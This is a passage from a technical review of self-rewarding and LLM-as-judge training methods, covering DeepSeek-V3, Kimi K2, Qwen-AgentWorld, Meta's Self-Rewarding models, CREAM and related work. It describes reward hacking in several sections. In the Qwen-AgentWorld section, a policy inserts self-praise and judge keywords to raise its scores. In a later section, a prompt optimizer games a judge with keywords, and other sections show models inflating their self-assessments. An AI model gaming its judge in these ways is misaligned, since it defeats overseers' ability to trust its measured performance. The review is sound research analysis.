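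DeepSeek's researchers credit the method with "notable alignment effects" and a significant improvement in subjective evaluations. Their account of self-rewarding gives no figures for that improvement and no comparison with a run without the votes. It also doesn't specify whether the voting model was a fixed copy or changed during training, which strongly affects whether errors can build up. The written constitution remained as an outside signal, and the researchers added further constitutional inputs to steer the model. V3's strong overall results are weak evidence of the votes' effect, since they also depend on its pretraining and on rule-based rewards.

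An independent experiment gives some reason for concern about DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared three ways of writing prompts and used V3 to score how well the answers, including some of its own, met the user's goal.

| Model that wrote the answers | Lowest average across the three prompt types | Highest average |
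|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Qwen | 3.67 | 4.48 |
| Kimi | 3.70 | 4.33 |

The study attributes the gap to the judge's substantial bias toward its own outputs. That is plausible, but these scores can't rule out that part of the gap exists because DeepSeek's answers were better. The experiment also didn't train any models.

Even if the bias is real, its effect on self-training is unclear. When one policy writes all the candidates and every answer gets the same bonus for sounding like DeepSeek, subtracting the average score removes that bonus. But if every answer got a near-perfect score, the policy would have little to learn from. And if the judge favors particular habits of phrasing, answers with more of those habits will score higher, and training will make the habits more common.

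DeepSeek's later work mostly either gave the judge more outside information or avoided using a judge. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model released in January 2025, DeepSeek relied on rule-based rewards because it had found that learned reward models may lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general tasks in V3.2, released later that year, it used a reward model that writes out its evaluation using a separate rubric for each prompt.

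Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published in 2025, trains such a judge. The judge reads a question and several answers, writes principles suited to that question, critiques each answer against them, and scores it. A rule then compares the scores with an existing label that marks the best answer. For example, if the label marks A as best and the judge gives A 7 points and B 5, the judge receives a reward of +1. If it scores B higher, it receives −1.

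The "self" in the method's name refers to the model writing its own principles. Outside labels determine whether those principles led to a good verdict, and the method trains a judge rather than a policy that grades its own answers. The main tests measure how often the judge agrees with labelled preferences. They don't show whether a policy trained against this judge for thousands of updates would learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments suggest that good agreement at the start doesn't prevent this.

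### Kimi K2: updating the critic on answers that can be checked

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, tried to keep the judge accurate as the policy changed. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) combined rewards for tasks with checkable answers and a "self-critique rubric reward" for open-ended tasks. With the self-critique reward, the model learns from evaluating its own outputs.

K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, then compares them in pairs itself, using rubrics. Some rubrics describe general values, some prohibit known reward hacks, and others, written by people, cover particular kinds of request. The results of these comparisons become the reward.

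The policy also works on problems with checkable answers, and the Kimi team uses those attempts to keep updating the critic. Suppose K2 writes two solutions to an algebra problem and a program finds that only one is right. If the critic prefers the wrong one, the update corrects the critic. An outside signal therefore guides at least some of the critic's changes during training. The DeepSeek-V3 report describes no comparable correction for the model's votes.

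The method depends on better judgment on checkable problems carrying over to problems without a checkable answer. This probably happens for some skills, such as noticing that an argument contradicts itself. It is harder to see how training on algebra would help the critic recognize that a confident essay is wrong about history, or that a warm reply is unhelpful. The training does not directly correct errors that never affect a checkable task.

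Moonshot's rubrics suggest where such errors might appear. They prohibit opening with compliments to the user and explaining why the answer is good, much like the ban on self-praise added to SALMON in 2023. The Kimi team warns that the rubrics may favor answers that sound confident when the question is ambiguous. Self-judging could then amplify an error that comes from the instructions rather than from the model's lack of knowledge.

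Besides the checkable tasks, the outside signals included existing preference datasets, from which the critic first learned to judge, and rubrics contributed by people. To limit forgetting, the team also mixed training on selected high-quality examples into reinforcement learning, which resembles the pretraining updates that Ouyang and colleagues used against the alignment tax. But *Kimi K2* reports no experiment that removes only the self-critique reward or freezes only the critic. The model's good benchmark scores therefore don't show whether the self-critique reward helped, did nothing, or did some harm that the other training outweighed.

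### Qwen-AgentWorld: praise that looks like program output

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the clearest recent account of a policy gaming a language model judge. The team trained models to imitate the environments in which AI agents work, so that agents can practice in simulation. For example, given a command typed into a terminal, the model predicts the text that the terminal will show next.

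During reinforcement learning, a language model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward was the average score times 5, so it ranged from 5 to 25. Some tasks also had a small program that gave 25 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The team combined the judge's reward with the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1.

The policy learned to insert self-praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores went up without the simulation becoming more accurate. Self-praise is harder to spot here than at the end of a chatbot's answer, because real software prints success messages too.

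The researchers used three countermeasures:

- The checking programs reward correctness, and praise has no effect on them.
- The judge's instructions separate content that must match exactly, such as the contents of a file written earlier, from content that only needs to be plausible. Praise earns nothing where an exact match is required.
- The program passes only the marked prediction to the judge, so the judge never sees any praise in the policy's reasoning.

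The checking programs alone may not be enough to offset self-praise. Suppose the 9-to-1 ratio applies to each prediction. An accurate prediction that the judge rates 3 out of 5 gets 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 16. A wrong prediction rated 4 because of self-praise still scores higher, with 0.9 × 20 + 0 = 18. Most of the protection would then have to come from making the judge harder to fool. Zuo and colleagues report that the full design trained stably, but they don't report how often self-praise occurred before and after the fixes or test each fix separately.

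It also isn't clear that this reward came from the model itself. The team chose GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, as the judge for its benchmark after comparing it with models from Google and Anthropic, but the paper doesn't name the judge used in reinforcement learning. If that was also GPT-5.2, the policy was exploiting another company's model. If it was a Qwen model, the case is closer to self-judgment, but still not the same as a policy scoring its own work. The paper also doesn't describe any updates to the judge during training. The result is good evidence that policies find weaknesses in language model judges, but we can't tell from it whether a model is especially good at finding weaknesses in its own judging.

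One pattern in the published scores is worrying. The team tested its largest model, with 397 billion parameters, using both a judge and a separate set of rule-based checks. The table compares this model with the Qwen model that training started from.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, all environments | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| Rule-based checks, all environments | 60.0 | 67.1 |
| Judge's score, search engine | 30.8 | 37.8 |
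| Rule-based checks, search engine | 63.5 | 59.0 |

Both measures improved overall, but on simulated search results the judge's score rose by 7 points while the rule-based score fell by 4.5. A policy that had learned to score well with judges would produce this pattern. However, the comparison covers the whole pipeline, including further pretraining and fine-tuning before any reward was used. The rule-based checks also test different skills, such as following special instructions about what the simulated search engine should reveal. The smaller, 35-billion-parameter model improved on both measures for search. The larger model's drop could therefore have several causes, and Zuo and colleagues don't investigate it.

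Their evidence on capability erosion is better, because one experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. They took a 35-billion-parameter model that had received only general fine-tuning, trained it to predict environments, and tested it as an agent with no further training. It improved on all seven benchmarks, three of which covered kinds of tasks that were absent from the training. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 64.5% to 67.9%, and its score on a test of calling software functions rose from 62.3 to 71.3.

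These results make broad damage to the model's abilities as an agent unlikely. But all seven tests involve acting through software, and predicting what software will do is useful practice for that. The tests don't show what happened to abilities that such practice wouldn't help, such as translation or recalling facts without a search tool. Training also used the judge's reward and the rule-based reward together, so the experiment can't show what the judge's reward would have done alone.

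## Self-Rewarding Language Models: preference data the model labels itself

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, trained Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human examples and then had the model choose its own training pairs for two rounds. This smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of self-judgment than the commercial models do.

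Yuan and colleagues also let the judge change during training. The same weights generate the answers and score them, so each round of training changes both skills. In SALMON and Constitutional AI, by contrast, labelling ended before reinforcement learning began. Yuan and colleagues hoped that the judge would improve along with the answers, so that the original human labels would no longer limit the quality of the reward.

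### From twelve scores to one training pair

The human examples came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The researchers used 3,200 top-ranked answers to teach the model to follow instructions, and built 1,630 examples to teach it to judge answers. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written evaluations, so a version of Llama 2 trained on the 3,200 answers wrote the evaluations. The researchers kept only the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking of the answers. Fine-tuning the base model on both sets produced the first model, M1.

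Each later round has five steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, with a short justification, and the program averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If the averages are equal, the program drops the prompt.
5. The current model trains on the pairs and becomes the next model.

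M1's labels produced 3,964 pairs for training M2, and M2's labels produced 6,942 for M3.

The scoring prompt is an example of LLM-as-a-judge, the practice of prompting a language model to grade answers. It awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Suppose the prompt asks why bread goes stale, and the model scores its answers like this:

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
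|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| B: correct, with some detail | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| C: long and polished, with one false claim | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 |
| D: correct but rambling | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |

The program keeps C as the preferred answer and A as the rejected one, and discards B and D. The rubric has no point specifically for being true. The closest is the fifth point, for reflecting expert knowledge, but a polished false claim can look expert. Training on this pair makes answers like C more likely and short correct answers like A less likely.

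The researchers also tried a simpler method, fine-tuning on answers that had received a perfect five, without any rejected answers. Adding 11,254 of these perfect-score answers brought no improvement. The perfect scores were not very reliable. On a held-out set of human rankings, only about 42% of the answers that M1 gave a five were the ones people had ranked highest.

### How the model learns from a pair

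The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the objective that SALMON uses, with β again setting the size of the KL penalty. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the policy that maximizes this objective has an exact form:

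π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

An answer's reward therefore depends on how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the starting model. This quantity is called the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss, where Z(x) cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt:

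L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

At the start both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the bracket has to reach 20 before the model gives the chosen answer an 88% chance of being better. By then the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of nearly 500 million. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this takes a relative shift of only about 4% per token in answers of 500 tokens.

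The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. It can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one's log-probability drops faster, and it doesn't specify which other answers gain the lost probability. Like the usual KL penalty, it doesn't directly protect abilities outside the training prompts.

### Better answers or longer ones?

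In the AlpacaEval 2 test, GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The table lists the win rates and the other main measurements.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
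| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.19%) and Llama 2-Chat (13.87%). But its answers were more than twice as long as M1's, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped. They also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and later models beat the baseline by more. Length can sway people too, so this small check doesn't settle whether the longer answers helped.

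*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, repeated self-rewarding on the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a rule that favored shorter answers when scores were close. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters over four rounds, and the length-adjusted win rate still rose from 25.5% to 35.5%. Longer answers therefore can't explain the whole gain, at least for that model and judge.

The AlpacaEval win rate did not improve for mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They suspect that Open Assistant contains too few reasoning prompts. Another possible reason is that a model that can't solve a problem has trouble recognizing a wrong solution, as Song and colleagues found for small models on school mathematics.

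The judge improved mostly before self-rewarding started. The rankings of a model trained only on the 3,200 instruction examples matched human rankings 65.1% of the time. Adding the judging examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added 3 percentage points. The test used answers written by people, whereas during self-rewarding the judge scored the model's own increasingly long answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's proxies failed after a similar shift.

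### Nine tests of knowledge and reasoning

The paper's most direct evidence on whether the model lost capabilities comes from nine standard benchmarks. They cover school science (the two ARC tests and OpenBookQA), everyday and social common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and SIQA), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and factual questions (Natural Questions).

| Benchmark | Llama 2 (base) | M1 | M2 | M3 | Change, M1 to M3 |
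|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 80.20 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 | −5.79 |
| ARC Challenge | 57.40 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 | −4.38 |
| HellaSwag | 85.30 | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 | −1.70 |
| SIQA | 50.70 | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 | −3.74 |
| PIQA | 82.80 | 82.92 | 81.94 | 80.79 | −2.13 |
| GSM8K | 56.80 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 | −2.57 |
| MMLU | 68.90 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 | +0.03 |
| OpenBookQA | 60.20 | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 | +0.80 |
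| Natural Questions | 25.30 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 | −3.62 |

Seven of the nine scores fell in both rounds of self-rewarding, which took the model from M1, the last version before the self-made reward, to M3. The average over all nine went from 64.4 to 62.9 and then 61.8. Yuan and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that the models mostly kept their abilities. M1 is the right baseline because the human examples had already raised several scores, so a comparison with the base model would miss some of the decline. On Natural Questions, for instance, M3 still beats the base model by more than 6 points, although self-rewarding had undone about a third of the earlier gain.

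The drop may not mean that the model forgot what it learned in pretraining. For five of the tests, including ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the program picks the option the model gives the highest probability, and the model never writes an answer. Yuan and colleagues warn that such scores may not reflect what the model can do. A model that has learned to write long, chatty answers may give a short option less probability without having forgotten anything. But scores also fell on GSM8K and Natural Questions, which require a written answer, though exact-match grading could have penalized wordiness. The score on MMLU, the broadest knowledge test of the nine, didn't change, which is evidence against general forgetting.

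The model probably lost a little of what it learned in pretraining, but the cause is unknown. The researchers expected some decline because their prompts had little to do with these tests, and Ouyang and colleagues had seen a similar "alignment tax" with human feedback. The paper has no comparison run with better labels, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from the model's own judgments.

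### Help from people and other models

The experiment also relied on outside signals other than the human examples. Llama 2-Chat, which generated the prompts, had been trained on Meta's large preference dataset. Claude 2 was used to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the latest checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous checkpoint's. These comparisons weren't part of the loss, but they determined which checkpoint was kept, and may have ended training before over-optimization became visible. GPT-4 then graded the results.

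When the researchers left out the judging examples, the model often failed to follow the scoring format, and the scores it gave tended toward 4. That left 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, and the resulting models improved much less. The wording of the scoring prompt also mattered. Scores from an earlier prompt with a different five-point scale matched only 26.6% of human rankings, compared with 65.1% for the prompt they adopted. Human rankings therefore also helped determine the judge's instructions.

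Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They ran three iterations in one setting, counting the initial fine-tuning as the first, and left open whether reward hacking can happen in this framework.

### How labelling errors compound

When the judge shares its weights with the policy, training on a wrong label can affect later labels in two ways. It makes the overrated kind of answer more common among the next round's candidates, and it changes the weights that will score them.

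The second effect is easiest to see when the implicit reward is used to judge answers. Suppose two equally good answers have implicit rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, a difference that is just noise. The program marks the first as better, and DPO pushes the rewards apart, say to 3 and −3. In the next round the gap is 6, so the noise now looks like a strong preference. When the model judges through a written prompt instead, training on answers affects its scores less directly, because scoring an answer and writing it are different tasks. M2 and M3 judged slightly better than M1, so errors don't have to accumulate.

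In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested self-rewarding in smaller models. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters on about 3,400 human examples, then ran two rounds of self-rewarding on prompts that included questions, without the answers, from five science, common-sense and mathematics benchmarks. Models of this size were poor at following a judging prompt, so most runs used the implicit reward to rank five answers per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks' test questions.

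| Model and source of labels | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, own labels | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-2, own labels with a penalty on large shifts | 49.35 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama-2, outside labels | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama-3, own labels | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3, own labels with a penalty on large shifts | 80.24 | 81.03 | 81.81 |
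| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama-3, outside labels | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

Yuan and colleagues lacked this comparison. Llama-2 gained 10 points with labels from a separate reward model, which Wang and colleagues improved further using the benchmarks' own answers. It lost more than 9 points with its own labels, nearly all in the second round. Both runs used DPO and the same choice of prompts, so these can't explain the loss. Training on its own labels did little or no harm to the stronger Llama-3.

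The result is good evidence of error amplification but weak evidence about unrelated abilities, because the training prompts came from the same benchmarks as the test. Wang and colleagues obtained it mainly with the implicit reward. When they used a judging prompt instead, as in the original method, performance began to fall in the first round.

### CREAM: comparing the judge with its predecessor

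CREAM's remedy is to trust the labels less when consecutive versions of the model disagree. The current model and the previous one both rank the five answers to each prompt, and the program measures their agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Five answers form ten pairs. If the two models order eight pairs the same way and two differently, τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The consistency rate is C = (τ + 1)/2, or 0.8 here, and the loss becomes

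L = C · L(best answer preferred) + (1 − C) · L(worst answer preferred)

When C is 0.8, the model trains mostly on the preference label but partly on its reverse, which stops it from becoming overconfident. Constitutional AI's graded labels had a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues motivate CREAM with pairs of similar quality, from which the model should learn less. But their algorithm averages the measured rate C over all prompts in a round, so it chooses one level of doubt for the whole dataset and gives clear and doubtful pairs the same weight. A hand-picked constant did almost as well for Llama-2, scoring 49.95 against CREAM's 50.51, but the measured rate had a clearer advantage for Llama-3, scoring 83.37 against 81.29.

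Plain self-rewarding was very unstable. In the first comparison for Llama-3, the average τ was −0.22, so the new model reversed more of the old model's orderings than it kept. The two models ranked the same answers best and worst for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance. With CREAM, τ was 0.46 in the first comparison and 0.84 in the second.

As with DeepSeek-V3's votes, however, a misconception that both versions share counts as agreement and keeps C high. Even with CREAM, accuracy at ranking pairs stayed at or below about 70%. Wang and colleagues report that the regularization also helped prevent degeneration in runs up to a sixth model. For Llama-2, though, it mostly prevented harm, and the gain over M1 was about 1 point, compared with 10 from outside labels.

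### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge on its own verdicts

In the original method, the pairs train the model to write answers, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds pairs that train judging directly. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and evaluates each one 11 times. The program selects the answer whose scores vary most, and the model, acting as "meta-judge", compares that answer's evaluations two at a time. The evaluation that wins most often and the one that wins least often become a preference pair for DPO.

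When the length rule's parameter ρ is 0.4 and scores run from 3.8 to 4.8, answers scoring at least 4.4 count as good enough, and the program chooses the shortest of them. It rejects the longest answer scoring between 3.8 and 4.2.

After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate over GPT-4 Turbo reached 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with the same length rule. Before this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had scored 22.9%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the score was 29.1%, compared with 27.3% for self-rewarding, a difference within the margin of error.

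It is less clear that better judging produced the gain. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, only slightly more than the untrained model's 56.0%. When each judge chose its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the choices after meta-rewarding and 64.4% after plain self-rewarding. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the rise didn't last.

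The meta-judge developed biases of its own. When two evaluations gave different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were the same, its preference for one position rose from 48% to 88%. The judge learned from these verdicts, and the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say the remaining position bias hindered further progress in the third.

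The paper's main tests are chat benchmarks graded by GPT-4. The researchers also checked multi-turn conversation, which their single-turn training might have damaged, and the second-turn score fell by no more than 0.1 out of 10. That is reassuring about multi-turn conversation, but it doesn't show whether the model kept its factual knowledge.

As the model improves, even its worst answers score well, and the two answers in a pair become hard to tell apart. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by taking rejected answers from a past version of the model and chosen answers from a "future" version. It reports better results than plain self-rewarding on every model tested, with the past answers contributing more than the future ones. The wider contrast gives DPO a clearer signal, but it doesn't correct errors in the judge's scoring. The model may also learn to prefer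 whatever distinguishes newer answers from older ones, including flaws it has recently acquired.

### Labels from probabilities instead of scores

Some methods avoid asking for a verdict. In Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, the method, called DLMA, uses two opposing prompts. The positive prompt p₊ describes an AI that follows strict ethical guidelines, and the negative prompt p₋ describes one that will produce any content. The model writes one answer under each, and the program then computes

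R = log(π(a₁|p₊)/π(a₁|p₋)) − log(π(a₂|p₊)/π(a₂|p₋))

If answer a₁ is 8 times as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one, and a₂ is half as likely, then R = 2.08 + 0.69 = 2.77, which favors a₁. DLMA then limits R to a fixed range and adds it to the DPO loss as the margin by which a₁ should lead a₂.

On a safety test judged by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter version of DLMA won 56% of comparisons against a model trained on written AI verdicts and lost 8%. So for weak models, probabilities can be a better source of labels than written verdicts. The claim that DLMA surpasses training on human preferences is weaker, because it won 40% of comparisons against RLHF and lost 38%. People still wrote the contrasting prompts, and R measures what the model associates with the wording of those prompts. Liu and colleagues checked for damage using perplexity, which measures how predictable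 text is but can't detect lost knowledge.

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) chooses training pairs using the gap in implicit reward between two answers, the quantity that DPO multiplies by β. It begins with UltraFeedback, an existing set of labelled preferences, so it has a substantial outside signal. After a first pass over all the pairs, it keeps the 70% with the largest gaps and replaces the rest with pairs the model generates and labels itself. It mixes the gaps from the latest two rounds to reduce any bias from a single version of the model.

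With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, SeRA won 73% of comparisons with the starting model on UltraFeedback prompts, against 60% for ordinary DPO and 64% for an iterative version. Claude 3 judged the comparisons. Training only on self-generated pairs worked less well than mixing them with the original data, and performance dipped slightly when there were three times as many self-generated pairs as original ones. Ko and colleagues suggest model bias or a lack of variety as possible reasons.

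SeRA's filter removes noisy labels well, including ones the researchers deliberately reversed, but it could also discard valuable corrections. If a human label contradicts a strong preference in the model, the gap will be small or negative, and SeRA will treat the label as noise.

### What the 2026 guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why repeated self-rewarding succeeds. Their reward is the log-probability that the current model πₜ gives to its own answer:

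rₜ(x, y) = log πₜ(y|x)

One version of the DPO loss makes the difference in implicit reward between two answers match the difference in their log-probability under the current model, πₜ, so it doesn't need chosen and rejected labels. If training fits this perfectly, the next model is proportional to πₜ raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, answers with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and after another round to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Researchers call this concentration on already favored answers sharpening, and it happens whether or not those answers are correct.

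Let y* be the answer the final model considers most likely. After T rounds with n pairs each, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the model gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less:

share ≲ (1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the average of 1/π₀(y*|x) for the starting model's top answers, so it is large when that model is unsure. c is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that c and γ stay above zero, that β shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and that the family of possible models contains the exact solution to the training objective.

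Fu and colleagues emphasize the second term in the bracket, which contains κ₀ and shrinks exponentially with more rounds. They interpret this as self-correction that overcomes a poor start. But their definition of c also covers the starting model, so 1/c is at least κ₀. The first term is therefore at least as large as the second from the beginning, so more rounds can at most halve the bracket, and most of the difficulty of a poor start remains in c.

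c is also tiny for long answers. If a model gives each token of its favorite 200-token answer a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole answer is about 7 in 10 billion. The bound is then informative only when n is somewhere above a billion, but Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 pairs per round.

Even where the bound is tight, it measures only the model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct. A model that gives 99% probability to a wrong answer on every prompt satisfies the bound as well as one that gives 99% to the right answer. The theorem is therefore compatible with the fall in Llama-2's accuracy, and it doesn't justify the paper's claim of a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

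The theorem also uses a different reward from the original method. It rewards an answer by its log-probability under the policy, so an answer the policy rarely produces can't score highly. Yuan and colleagues' judge can give such an answer a high score, which is how it could add information beyond the policy's existing preferences. CREAM and SeRA use rewards closer to the theorem's, but they compare an answer's current probability with its probability under an earlier model, so an unlikely answer can still earn a high reward. Log-probability also tends to favor short answers, because every additional token lowers it, whereas the average answer more than doubled in length under Yuan and colleagues' judge. The theorem avoids this issue by giving all answers the same length.

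## One model as writer and grader: the essay-editing experiment

Self-rewarding training changes a model's weights every round, so a drop in accuracy may come from bad labels or lost knowledge. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, avoided this ambiguity by not training the model. They used one OpenAI model as both author and judge. As author it rewrote essays, and as judge it scored them and suggested changes. People graded the same essays.

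### Five rounds of rewriting

The experiment started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. Each round had two steps:

1. The judge gave written feedback on the current essay and scored it from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and overall.
2. The author used the feedback and scores to write a new version.

Pan and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, always using the same model as writer and grader. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. They showed each role either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model.

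The human scores came from 23 hired native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay using the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same sequence. An "offline" copy of the judge also graded each version, without seeing the earlier rounds or influencing the rewriting.

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the editing rounds, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but were rising by the end.

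For GPT-3.5, the human graders' scores and the judge's scores both kept improving only on conventions. On depth, details and style, the human scores stopped improving after one round or later fell.

One sequence in the paper suggests how this happens. The essay describes a student learning to lead a choral speaking team, and the judge asks for more on how the experience shaped the student's leadership. The writer adds two general sentences about trust and inspiration, along with some adjectives, and the judge raises the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round, the writer returns the same text, but the judge lowers the depth score to 8 and the details score from 9 to 7.

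### What fixed weights rule out

The model's weights never changed, so it can't have lost anything it learned in pretraining, and in a new conversation it would write and grade as it did before the experiment. The widening gap therefore comes from judge error under optimization, without any forgetting. This also means that a fall in human ratings during self-training doesn't prove forgetting, since ratings can fall the same way while the model's knowledge is intact.

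Pan and colleagues did not report a run with human feedback or one without any feedback, so repeated rewriting may have made the essays worse regardless of the judge. Even so, the judge's scores did not reflect the decline.

For GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The length of the context can't explain this, because the gap appeared when both roles saw one round but not when one role saw three and the other saw one. However, each combination had only 23 starting essays, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

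Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they run on the same model. Both would then favor the same edits, including ones that make the essay worse. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain the result, since the offline judge had the same weights and agreed with people. Either the shared conversation also contributed, or the offline judge did better because the author's edits weren't aimed at raising its scores.

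*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar failure in AI agents that improve their own prompts. One judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords, so the optimizer rewrote the prompt to put those keywords in a standard introduction to every explanation. The scores went up, although the introduction added nothing.

### Do models favor their own writing?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own text above other text that people rate as equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, examined whether it depends on self-recognition, the ability to distinguish one's own text from others'. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then compare their own summaries with those of other models and people. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model which summary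 was better and which one it had written. They averaged the results over both orders of the summaries because GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, and Llama 2 in 89%.

The models tended to prefer their own summaries. GPT-4 recognized its own with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

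Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled the summaries with their sources, then swapped the labels. On one dataset, each of the two GPT models preferred whichever summary carried its own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models overrate their own work as they revise it. In the main test, each model translated sentences into English, then listed the errors in its translation and tried to fix them, for ten rounds. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, with a minimum score of −25. Bias was the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the translations. On 50 translations from Yoruba that a person graded before and after the revisions, the bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6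 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations became more fluent but not measurably more accurate.

One sentence described four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two revisions, the translation had the same mistakes and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 had raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0.

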